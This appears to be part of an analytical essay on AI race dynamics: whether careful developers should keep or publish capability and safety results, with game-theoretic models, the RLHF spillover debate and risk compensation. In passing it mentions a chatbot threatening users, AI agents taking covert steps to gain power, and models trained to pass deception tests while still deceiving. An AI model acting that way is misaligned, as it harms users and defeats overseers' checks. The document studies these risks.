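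Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued more broadly in 2025 against building AGI in secret. He argued that a secret project would leave the hardest safety questions to the few people inside it, when far more people could be looking for mistakes. He also objected that a small group would gain enormous power before the public, or even much of the government, knew the system existed.

Kokotajlo's argument applies most strongly to hiding the system itself. A company can announce what its model can do and how it tested the model for dangers, while keeping the training method private. Krakovna separated technical information, such as code and research papers, from strategic information, such as a company's goals and forecasts. Releasing strategic information would address part of Kokotajlo's concern about power, and outsiders could at least question the test results. But they could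 not check the parts of a safety case that depend on how the model was built. Rivals would also learn from the announcement what is possible and how far behind they are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that knowledge often made the race more dangerous.

Secrecy also makes it harder to hire. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputation, and Bostrom thought this motive was probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from proving themselves. A careful company that forbids publication may lose them to a less careful one that allows it, and they will take what they know with them. MIRI expected more trouble attracting and evaluating new researchers, since it would have fewer chances to try out a collaboration. It also expected donors to have more trouble judging whether its work deserved their money.

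Secrecy can also make careful teams duplicate work. If two teams each hide the same discovery, each has to make it separately, and the months they waste could have gone into safety. MIRI acknowledged that the longer it waited to release a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they were to find it independently.

Even a small delay to the careful team's safety work can cancel the benefit of secrecy. In the version of the example where a four-month secret puts the careful team ahead by ten days, the team loses that lead if secrecy adds two weeks to its safety work. It might easily lose that much time through a delayed hire or an error that an outside reader would have spotted.

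A team can avoid some of these drawbacks by sharing a result with a few others. MIRI wanted to be able to share its findings with other closed safety groups, or with groups strongly committed to security and the common good. Bostrom proposed that trusted leading groups coordinate their research or, ideally, pool it. Pooling would reduce duplication and give each team some outside critics, but each new partner could also leak the result.

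Somebody also has to decide which groups to trust, and Bostrom, like Dai, expected most groups to think well of their own motives, deservedly or not. A team that overrates its own care will also overrate the value of its secrets, because it will assume that secrecy gives more time to a careful team.

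## When does publishing a capability result help a careful team?

A careful team that has fallen behind has no lead to protect, and it gains when other developers publish. Suppose it needs 32 months of capability work and five months of safety work, while the careless team needs only 30 months of capability work. If the careless team publishes everything it has done so far, the careful team can skip the two months by which it trails and finish after 35 months instead of 37. The careless team still finishes five months earlier because of the careful team's safety work.

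Coming second may not matter much in an ordinary market. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that a latecomer can use the front-runner's research for free and knows more about its customers and the rules it will face. Some of the studies the paper cites found that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. But they won't help a careful team that comes second if the first very powerful system determines what happens afterwards.

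### Publishing to gain allies

Publishing may also attract job applicants who want to build a reputation as researchers. Other developers who adopt the team's methods may ask it for advice, and some may share their own results in return.

In an early online debate about secrecy in AI research, one participant argued that well-meaning teams would win the race by sharing. Giving away a valuable result is a sacrifice, so it is a credible sign of good intentions. A team that shares nothing looks selfish and gets no technical help. The participant accepted that badly intentioned teams would pick up some source code, but thought that a large cooperative network would still outpace them. The main objection was that openness gives secretive teams an advantage, because they can combine everything the open teams publish with their own private results.

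A calculation with invented numbers shows when each side is right. Four careful teams and one careless team each make a different discovery that saves 3 months of capability work. The careless team keeps its discovery to itself.

| What the careful teams do | Each careful team saves (months) | The careless team saves (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their discoveries secret | 3 | 3 |
| Publish, and outsiders get the full benefit | 12 | 15 |
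| Publish, and outsiders get half the benefit | 12 | 9 |
| Share only with one another | 12 | 3 |

Outsiders might get only half the benefit if the papers leave out practical details that the careful teams explain to one another. With four careful teams, publishing improves their position relative to the careless team as long as outsiders get less than three quarters of the benefit. With n careful teams, the limit is 1 − 1/n, which is 90% for ten teams and 50% for two.

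Sharing only within the network works better than publishing if the members can keep a secret. But they first have to find each other, and publishing helps with that. Publishing doesn't reliably show that a team is careful, since a careless company may publish to attract staff. The participant who defended openness conceded that bad teams would have to pretend to be good, and might even convince themselves that they were.

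Askell and colleagues listed five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on developing AI responsibly. The companies trust one another, gain a lot if they all cooperate, and lose a lot if none of them do. Each also loses little if a partner fails to reciprocate, and gains little by failing to reciprocate itself. A careful team that leads the field meets the last two conditions poorly when it exchanges capability results, because it could lose its lead by sharing its best result, and its partners are tempted to take that result without sharing their own. A team in the middle of the field risks less. Either team could start by exchanging minor results to see whether its partners reciprocate.

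### What if every laboratory published everything?

So far, careful teams have shared results to win. Gan (2026) found in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that complete openness could lead competing laboratories to choose a slower pace.

The model in this economics preprint covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical laboratories divide their computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research always gets 5%. Each laboratory chooses a fixed research share, the fraction of its computing power that goes to capability research.

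The *hazard* is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has happened yet. It rises with capability, and comes partly from using powerful models and partly from training stronger ones whose properties nobody knows. Safety knowledge accumulates and lowers the hazard at every later stage. With Gan's numbers, a year of safety research cuts the later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower laboratory therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but spends more months at that level. Over most of the range that matters in the model, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure.

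Speed also improves a laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a full year multiplies them by 2.5. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level. Laboratories that lose still have valuable businesses, but a catastrophe at any one of the three destroys all three businesses and the prize.

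### When is another month of delay worthwhile?

The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over the whole period. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 means a 75% chance. V is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers H. If V is 0.01, a month's delay raises the laboratories' expected payoff by about 1%.

Under a common rule that makes every laboratory wait a month, H falls by V. Each laboratory loses r, the monthly discount rate, because it gets its payoff a month later. Nobody's chance of winning the prize changes. The wait is worthwhile for them if

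V ≥ r

A laboratory that waits alone makes only its own systems safer. With N identical laboratories, these carry 1/N of the total hazard, so H falls by only V/N. The laboratory still loses r, and its chance of winning also falls. Let κ measure how strongly the prize depends on finishing early. When all the laboratories are level, each has a chance of 1/N, and a month's delay lowers that chance by κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N). If the prize makes up a fraction π of everything the laboratories stand to gain, this costs the one that waits κπ(N − 1)/N of its expected payoff. It accepts the delay only if

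V/N ≥ r + κπ(N − 1)/N

and multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan used three laboratories, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5. With these values, the common rule justifies another month of delay if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%. For a laboratory in a race, the required reduction is about 8.3%, or 33 times as much, and 7.5 percentage points of that come from the prize.

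Now suppose that every laboratory publishes each capability finding immediately, so they all work from the same frontier. If one laboratory does less research and delays the frontier by a month, its rivals are also delayed by a month. It loses no ground to them, so the term with κ disappears. The delay also makes every laboratory's systems safer, so H falls by V instead of V/N. The laboratory loses only r, and it will accept the delay if V ≥ r. Immediate publication removes both reasons to race, so each laboratory prefers the same speed that the common rule would set.

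### How much slower would they go?

Gan calculated what the laboratories would do in each case:

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race with private results | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Private results, but no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule, or immediate publication of everything | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
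| Common rule that allows at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

In the model, computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do, so it grows nearly 2,900-fold in 69 months. By the end, a research share of 0.06%, which sounds like a complete stop, is more computing power than a laboratory's entire supply at the start. It is hard to see who would pay for all those chips if the laboratories did so little research with them.

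The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements about a scenario. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and set κ so that they would choose to do so. The model produced the much longer period and the much lower risk under coordination. Coordination reduces the risk by less if the danger is smaller to begin with. When Gan assumed a 25% chance of catastrophe in a race, coordination lowered it to 3.8%.

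More fundamentally, the result assumes that waiting makes AI safer. If safety knowledge didn't accumulate, delay would only mean more months of exposure to dangerous systems. Neither a common rule nor publication would then slow the laboratories down, since both lead to the same condition, V ≥ r. The model also leaves out the income a laboratory could earn by selling a better AI system sooner, which would give it another reason to hurry.

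The number of laboratories matters in a race but not under complete publication. In Gan's main version of the model, a racing laboratory needs a month of delay to lower H by 5.0% if there are two laboratories, 8.3% if there are three and 10.6% if there are four. With immediate publication, the condition is V ≥ r however many laboratories there are. Openness may bring more developers close to the frontier, as Bostrom expected, but in this model they would gain nothing by racing there.

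Bostrom and Gan both expect openness to shrink leads but reach opposite conclusions about safety. Bostrom assumed that a developer could still win by launching first, whereas in Gan's model developers share so completely that rushing gives them no advantage. Whether publishing helps a careful team therefore depends on how close real publication could come to complete sharing.

### Where real publication falls short

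Gan acknowledged that a laboratory that publishes late keeps a head start. If an embargo like the one reported at Google DeepMind gave one of Gan's three laboratories a six-month head start, its chance of winning the prize would rise from 33% to 44%. A one-month head start would raise it to only 35%. Short delays therefore do little harm if the prize depends only moderately on speed, but if the first laboratory to finish wins almost everything, even a one-month head start could be worth racing for.

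A laboratory might also publish most of its results and keep its best one. Like the careless team in the earlier table, it would then have everyone else's discoveries and one of its own. Other laboratories can't easily tell when a rival has withheld a result. Gan therefore presents the finding as a benchmark for complete publication, and does not claim that laboratories would publish everything without enforcement.

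The model leaves out foreign rivals. If three American companies publish everything, a Chinese company can read their results without publishing its own. The three could try to share only among themselves, but then they would have to keep a very large number of findings from leaking.

A more serious problem for careful teams is the assumption that all three laboratories are identical, each understanding the hazard and wanting to avoid it. The following case is inferred from Gan's equations and is not one of the paper's results. If one laboratory ignores the hazard, it still gains by finishing sooner under complete publication, so it spends as much computing power as it can on capability research, which is 95% because 5% goes to safety research. The speed of the shared frontier depends on the average share of computing power that the laboratories spend on capability research. Even if the two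 careful laboratories stop capability research completely, the average is about 32%, and the period lasts about 21 months instead of 69. The chance of a catastrophe is between 66% and 75%.

The two careful laboratories have gained less than three months by giving up capability research. They can't hold the frontier back because the careless laboratory publishes its discoveries, which moves the frontier forward for everyone. Gan's result therefore supports publishing among laboratories that all take the danger seriously, but it does not show that openness would restrain a careless one.

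A careful team also doesn't benefit from publishing if its rivals don't publish. They get its results without sharing their own, and any of them can still pull ahead, as the careless team did in the earlier example.

### Sharing with a rival that leaves the race

A leader can also share results with one rival on the condition that the rival stops competing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models such a deal between two states.

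In each period, a state decides whether to pay for research. Its research may produce a useful discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery could lead to transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage.

Under the deal, the state that is behind does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the other state one of its older ones, so the gap stays the same. The leader shares nothing after the discovery that ends the race. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to acting in their own interest, which usually means racing.

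The leader gains because it is certain to finish first. The follower gives up its chance of winning but receives a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one state is trying out new technology.

If ordinary discoveries are worth so little that a distant follower would rather give up, the deal is easiest when the follower is far behind. But if they are valuable enough, the follower will keep doing research however far behind it is, and a leader with a huge advantage may not think it worth sharing technology to make the follower stop. When the gap is very small, the follower would rather try to overtake. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the deal held when the leader was two discoveries ahead, but the follower would break it at a gap of one, and the leader would break it at a gap of three or more.

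Higher stakes can make agreement easier. When Stafford and Trager made losing the race less harmful in the same example, the leader had less to fear from competition and would not share technology, however large or small its lead.

If the leader pays the follower to stay out of the race but keeps its discoveries to itself, the gap grows until the follower is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The follower foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager still found some cases in which only payments would work.

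Cheating makes a deal harder but not always impossible. If the follower can do research in secret, it may still prefer to wait for the leader to share technology when the end of the race is far off or accidents would do a lot of harm. If the follower can't see what the leader has discovered, the two can agree that the leader will share on a fixed schedule, such as one discovery every ten periods. This deal may break down if the leader has bad luck and runs out of discoveries to share, because the follower can't tell whether it is cheating.

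Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Countries that could have built a bomb within a decade insisted on guaranteed access to civilian technology before signing. The evidence that the bargain works is mixed. Some studies have found that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also found that signing the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. Security guarantees from allies may also explain part of the restraint.

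Later proposals apply the same idea to AI. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes one by Cullen O'Keefe, in which a coalition of countries shares the benefits of AI with members that commit to safety rules and to limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities.

This kind of deal has an advantage over publishing everything for a careful leader, because the leader keeps its newest discoveries and therefore its lead. It could use the lead to do more safety work, though Stafford and Trager did not model spending on safety. But a careless leader could offer the same deal, and a careful follower that accepted it would give up its chance to build the first powerful system. The model also has only two players. With a third developer in the race, the leader would have to make a second deal or keep racing.

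### Revealing how capable a system is

A developer that keeps its methods private can still reveal what its systems can do. It might publish test scores for a model it has not yet released, or let an outside group examine it. Its rivals then learn how close the race is.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score (capability minus safety level) always wins. Knowing a rival's capability can raise the risk in this model, because a leader that finds its rival just behind has to cut safety to stay in front.

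Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the model so that the weaker team could win by luck. If the two teams' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first team wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here m measures how decisive a small advantage is. If one team's score is 0.1 higher, it wins 55% of the time when m is 2 and more than 99% of the time when m is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the case in which m is infinite.

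When teams learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are nearly level and cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the benefit when teams are far apart usually outweighs the harm when they are close. Public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was high.

They expected m to be low when builders must search widely for an idea that works, and high when a new technology is another version of an existing one. By that reasoning, disclosure would be riskier if the next important AI system were a larger version of today's models than if it required an unknown breakthrough. But nobody has measured m for AI.

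Fear of an imaginary rival can be dangerous too. During the Second World War, the United States did not know how far Germany had got with an atomic bomb, which was one reason it put speed ahead of safety. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail. But learning that a rival is ahead does not calm everyone, as the gambling states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* showed.

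In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, teams can't respond later to what a rival does. Fudenberg and Koh reached a more favourable view of disclosure in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can respond. If two firms agree to keep pace with safety research, each may keep to the agreement because the second would start racing if the first cheated. That threat is weaker if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product.

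Suppose capability can advance at a top speed of 1, safety advances at speed g, and a firm can hide its progress for a time L. By racing in secret, the firm can build a capability lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap because both are moving at top speed.

How much this matters depends on the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, safety advances at half the top speed. If the risk of disaster is also constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, their formulas give the following limits:

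| Risk of disaster per unit of time | Longest hidden period at which firms can still agree to go slowly |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | They can't agree, even with full openness |
| 0.6 | 0.09 units of time |
| 0.9 | 0.61 units of time |
| 1 or more | Any length |

So disclosure changes what firms do only when the danger is moderate. If the danger is low, they race anyway, and if it is very high, a firm has no reason to cheat even in secret. At moderate danger, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research group METR, follow their internal work and report on it before release.

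More visibility does not always help, however. A second paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies firms that race until they decide to stop for good. If a firm is slow to notice that its rival has stopped, the rival has little reason to stop first, and both may continue until disaster. With fast enough detection, both eventually stop.

The result is less simple if each firm suspects that its rival might never stop. When trust is moderate, better detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses little by continuing until it sees the other stop. Stopping without waiting for the rival becomes worthwhile only when detection is faster still. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), a preprint on ways to slow a race, also warns that verification could speed up the final sprint to deployment if it makes every developer's lead public.

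These disagreements come largely from differences in what developers can do with the information. If they can only choose how much safety work to skip, and a small advantage wins the race, a careful team that is nearly level with its rival may be safer if neither knows they are close. If they have agreed to slow down, each needs to know whether the other is doing so. An evaluator might be able to report whether each company has stayed within an agreed speed without revealing how far ahead it is.

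## Should safety results be published to everyone?

A careful team usually wants its rivals to use its safety results, whereas publishing its capability results helps them go faster. A more efficient safety method lowers the safety tax for every developer that learns of it, including those that would never have funded the research.

Suppose three developers will accept delays of up to six months, one month and two days, respectively, to make a system safer. Only the first will adopt a precaution that takes five months. If researchers cut the time to three weeks, the second will adopt it too, and if they cut it to a day, so will the third. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that reducing the cost of safety features makes future designers more likely to include them. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* credits Paul Christiano with distinguishing between getting developers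 to pay the alignment tax and reducing it. A team can reduce the tax without anyone else's agreement.

Publishing such a method also puts a careful team at little disadvantage in a race with a careless one. In the earlier example, the careful team finishes after 29 months and the careless team after 30. If a new method cuts the careful team's safety work from five months to two, it finishes after 26. The careless team was going to skip that work, so the method can't save it any time. It can still finish after 30 months without the method, or use it and finish a little later with a safer system. The method speeds up only rivals that were already doing the safety work. One of them might overtake the team that published, but a careful team would still finish first.

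Publishing also exposes the work to outside critics, which Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) count among its benefits in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* A safety method kept private until the last months of a system's development may reach other developers after they have settled their designs. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in development.

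All this assumes that the published method does nothing except make AI safer. Critics of publication doubt that many methods are like that.

### Did RLHF speed up the race?

The best-known dispute about spillover concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. This lets them train for qualities that people recognise but can't easily define, such as politeness.

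Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as safety research. He thought the simplest plausible ways to align AI would involve people judging what a system does, but most researchers he talked to considered such judgements too expensive to train on. He wanted to show that the basic method worked so that researchers could move on to harder problems, such as judging actions whose consequences people can't easily evaluate. A team at OpenAI completed its first RLHF project with language models in 2019, and others later applied the method to the company's products.

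A critic commenting on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) estimated that ChatGPT had advanced capability research as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which seemed to be the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3.

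Christiano replied that training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had designed it for conversation and made it easy to use, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He also thought people would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

Christiano also doubted that holding RLHF back would have gained much useful time, because developers who underestimate their models for longer invest less at first but catch up more abruptly later. He expected most effective safety work to happen once systems were close to being dangerous, so he valued extra time then more than extra time in 2018. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

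The two sides were closer than the $10 billion figure suggests. In a longer version of the exchange below *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. The other side replied that such an increase might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that OpenAI could have delayed AGI by one to four weeks by never releasing ChatGPT. The critic thought each of these extra dollars would do three to five times as much harm as the average dollar spent on AI, because more of the money would go directly towards AGI.

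The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which threatened and insulted some of its users in early 2023. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, and the critic called the result "economically unviable". If the critic was right, language models needed RLHF to become viable products. But the claim about Sydney's training was an outsider's guess, and one bad chatbot doesn't show that a good one required RLHF. Two versions of GPT-3 offered a closer comparison, since OpenAI had trained one with RLHF and the other on highly rated examples. Christiano had seen tests in which the RLHF version was modestly better, but OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions.

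These estimates aren't measurements, but they suggest that RLHF brought powerful AI forward by weeks rather than years. If it brought every developer forward by the same few weeks, it didn't change their order. The estimates are less useful against the charge that ChatGPT started a race, because a company that suddenly fears losing its main business may cut far more time from its safety work than RLHF saved anyone.

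### Can studying a model help someone build a better one?

*Interpretability* research studies what happens inside a model. It could reveal that a model is hiding something, but it could also show engineers how to improve the model. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two capability papers whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's interpretability work on *induction heads* had been a core motivation. Induction heads are parts of a language model that detect when a sequence from earlier in the text is starting again and predict that it will continue the same way.

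According to *Interpretability externalities case study*, a December 2022 paper proposed an architecture called H3. Transformers use a mechanism called attention, which compares each word with the others in the text, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much computing for this step. H3 used a different mechanism, for which the computing needed grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. A second architecture, Hyena, built on H3.

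Chan replied in 2023 that, as far as he knew, no capability gain inspired by interpretability had reached the best models or lasted as models grew, and that the same was true of most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks. His claim depends on what counts as interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* takes a broader view and credits long study of attention, much of it informal, with many fundamental improvements to models.

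The lack of large gains by 2023 is also weak reassurance about later work. Hobbhahn and Chan thought interpretability would probably become more useful for capability research as it became more useful for safety. It may have done little for capability because it didn't yet work well enough to be much use to anyone. They also expected a few findings to account for most of the effect, so a team shouldn't assume its next paper will be harmless because its earlier ones were.

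One participant in the H3 discussion expected most findings to help capability research more than safety research, because capability research is easier and employs more people. Another replied that this doesn't follow, because one more way to improve a model may help engineers little if they already know many, while safety researchers who have no way to detect deception could gain a great deal from a single method that works.

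Hobbhahn and Chan recommended deciding case by case how widely to share a result. A team can send it to a few trusted people, post it on a forum that many safety researchers read, put a paper online for everyone or present it at a major conference. Each step reaches more people, and a larger share of them care mainly about capability. Hobbhahn and Chan would be most cautious with basic insights into how neural networks work, which could lead to new architectures. They saw less risk in a method that only detects whether a model has learned a certain concept, and very little in another example of something already known. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher they consulted, thought the choice of project mattered more. He said that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else.

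### How much spillover is too much?

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed testing a method by measuring how much it improves safety and how much it improves general capability. The method passes if it improves safety relative to capability. More cautious researchers can look for methods that leave capability almost unchanged.

Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, which warns operators when a model receives input unlike its training data. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this. Suppose each extra percentage point of accuracy usually comes with two points of anomaly detection. A method that adds three points of accuracy and six of detection fails the test, because detection would have improved that much with any similar gain in accuracy. A method that adds six points of detection without changing accuracy passes. Hendrycks and Mazeika compared real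 classifiers and found that researchers could improve detection without substantially improving accuracy.

The test can also help researchers choose a narrower goal. A more truthful model may know more, report its confidence more accurately or be more willing to say what it believes. Knowing more is a capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advised safety researchers to work on the other two. They were also wary of training models on users' preferences, as RLHF does, because users prefer smarter models.

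The race example shows how much spillover a careful team can afford. Suppose it publishes a method that saves it u months of safety work but also makes everyone's capability work k times faster. With a lead of L months, the team's margin improves only if

u > L(1 − 1/k)

With a six-month lead, a 5% speed-up shortens the careful team's margin by about nine days, and a 20% speed-up shortens it by a month. If the method saves one month of safety work and speeds up capability work by 20%, the careful team finishes after 24 months and the careless team after 25, so the margin is still one month. But the first powerful AI arrives five months earlier, leaving everyone working on other safety problems five months less time.

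A rule against any spillover into capability work could make a team reject its best result, because the size of the safety gain matters as well as its ratio to the capability gain. For example, a method that saves three months of safety work and speeds up capability work by 5% helps the careful team far more than one that saves a week and has no spillover.

Capability tests can also miss the spillover that RLHF's critics feared most. The critics claimed that RLHF turned an existing model into something people would pay for, which attracted money and competitors. A researcher who had checked only whether RLHF improved a model's reasoning might have found little to worry about.

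### When developers spend a safety gain on performance

Even a safety method with no spillover may leave AI as dangerous as before if developers respond by building riskier systems. Taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity safer is called *risk compensation*. For example, a driver might go faster because the car has seat belts. The driver usually still ends up somewhat safer, but a company in a race has a stronger reason to take enough extra risk to cancel the safety gain.

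Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues studied this question in a 2022 working paper, and Modeling Cooperation turned their *safety-performance tradeoff model* into an interactive web app. In the model, a company can get more performance by accepting more risk. A published safety breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer, but it also lets a company build a higher-performing system without taking more risk than before. Competition pushes companies to use the breakthrough for performance, which can cancel the entire safety benefit.

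Publishing safety results still improves safety if companies have already reached a *performance boundary*, where further performance would be prohibitively expensive. This is because they can't convert the safety gain into more performance.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose each unit of performance above 8 adds 5 percentage points to the risk of disaster, and a new method cuts that to 2.5. Each developer builds the strongest system it can within the risk it will accept.

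| Developer | Performance before | Risk before | Performance after | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 10% risk, no performance limit | 10 | 10% | 12 | 10% |
| Accepts 10% risk, can't exceed 11 | 10 | 10% | 11 | 7.5% |
| Accepts 20% risk, can't exceed 11 | 11 | 15% | 11 | 7.5% |

The developer that accepts 20% risk gains the most safety because it was already at its performance limit. The one that accepts 10% uses part of the gain to reach its limit. If the method had cut the added risk by less than a third, that developer would have used the whole gain for performance and stayed at 10% risk. Modeling Cooperation likewise concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious, and that companies already somewhat careful may need a large improvement before they become any safer.

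This is a good reason to let careless developers have safety results, but it assumes that they use them and that the limit stays where it is. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that a safety improvement might encourage researchers to push the limit outwards, in which case companies would use up some of the gain. The limit can also move for other reasons. For example, a chip shortage that limits a company this year may be over by next year.

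Risk compensation doesn't appear in every model of a race. In the first example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level was 0.5. The leader would choose full safety if that reduced its capability by half a point instead of a whole point. Unlike a company that can earn more from a stronger system, a team in that model has no use for extra performance once it is sure of winning, because it wants only to finish first with the safest AI it can.

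Gan estimated that three racing laboratories would cancel 26–34% of the risk reduction from better safety research by speeding up, depending on how much the research improved. If safety research became 25% more productive at every laboratory and they kept the same speed, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories would raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. If safety research became twice as productive, the chance would be 32% at unchanged speed and 44% after the laboratories sped up.

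The starting figure of 75% is an assumption, so the fraction lost is more informative than the risks. Publishing a better safety method is still clearly worthwhile in Gan's model, but in Trager and colleagues' model companies can use up the whole gain. Modeling Cooperation mentions a case in which a breakthrough raises total risk, but considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires such restrictive assumptions.

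### Will careless developers use the method at all?

A careless developer that reads about a new safety method may take only the parts that improve its product. The ideal safety method would therefore have a *negative tax*, meaning that it makes a system both safer and more useful, so developers would adopt it out of self-interest.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that such methods already exist in weak forms. Its main example is RLHF, which makes models less likely to produce toxic or dangerous answers and also better at their tasks. By 2024 all the leading laboratories had adopted it to some degree, probably because they needed it to compete rather than out of fear of a catastrophe. Another example is OpenAI's o1 models, which were much harder to trick into giving harmful answers than an earlier model. The essay attributes the improvement to rewarding each step of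 the reasoning as well as the final answer, but a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it trained o1 that way.

Another commenter objected that raters can reward a model both for being helpful and for refusing dangerous requests, and a developer can use RLHF for the first without the second. A careless company could keep the same raters, software and training method but tell the raters to stop rewarding refusals. Its model would probably be at least as capable, and some customers would like it better. Adopting RLHF may therefore help a developer compete, even though using it for safety still puts the developer at a disadvantage.

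Another objection concerns what the tax measures. Safety research may make today's systems more useful on average, yet a safe, powerful AI may still be harder to build than an unsafe one. The essay accepts this distinction but expresses hope for methods whose safety and capability benefits can't be separated, such as building an AI that predicts people well because its own goals include theirs. It calls the general idea "fairly speculative and optimistic", and nobody has shown that such a method would work for a very powerful system.

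Some critics also think RLHF provides false reassurance, because it trains a model to avoid behaviour that people can recognise as bad but leaves faults they can't see. If developers release stronger systems because the visible faults are gone, this popular safety method could increase the danger. Christiano answered a similar charge by arguing that without RLHF, developers would cover up the same faults with cruder fixes. Researchers can also train models without RLHF when they want to study the faults it hides.

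Safety methods with a negative alignment tax, meaning that they also improve the product, make the dispute about spillover harder to settle. The improvement gives careless developers a reason to adopt the method, but it may also speed up the race. A method with no effect on capability passes Hendrycks and Mazeika's strictest test but gives careless developers no such reason to adopt it. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes a tax of zero as the best case, because nobody would then have a reason to deploy an unaligned system. Even then, a developer has to install the method and check that it works, and a company in a hurry may not bother.

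### What developers have adopted

The history of RLHF suggests that publication alone doesn't persuade developers to adopt a safety method. OpenAI published its first results in 2017. According to Christiano's critic, Anthropic was the only other laboratory with its own RLHF system when ChatGPT came out five years later, and many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI. Other laboratories adopted the method widely after ChatGPT showed that RLHF could help sell a product. Early RLHF was also hard to use, because training large language models this way required OpenAI to build a lot of software.

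Newer methods can be much cheaper to try. Chen and colleagues' AI agents found ways to repair known faults with about half an hour of training on a small model, so cost should not stop a small developer from using them. But the developer still has to care about the fault. Customers soon notice if a chatbot invents facts, while they may never find out that an AI agent sometimes takes covert steps to gain power.

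Developers may need outside pressure to adopt methods that customers don't value. Hendrycks and Mazeika hoped that early research would make some safety methods simple and reliable enough for regulators to require. Publishing safety results helps with this, because regulators can't easily require a method that only one company knows.

In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to Gan, the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, and each will bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. They could use these meetings to share methods that none of them would adopt alone. But the accord has no penalties, and the companies don't have to publish their audit results, so outsiders, especially companies that didn't sign, may not learn which methods they have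 adopted.

Publishing tests for dangerous behaviour requires more caution than publishing methods for preventing it. If a careful team publishes a test for deception, every developer can run it, but can also train a model to pass it. The model may then behave well on the published questions and still deceive people in ways the test doesn't cover. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore recommended keeping some tests private. A team could publish sample questions and an explanation of how its test works, and let an outside evaluator run the hidden questions on each company's models before release.

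## Which developers are careful, and do they stay careful under competition?

In the example of the two teams, each team's level of care stays the same. If real developers become less careful when a rival pulls ahead, anyone deciding what to publish has to consider how careful developers will be under competition, as well as how careful they are today.

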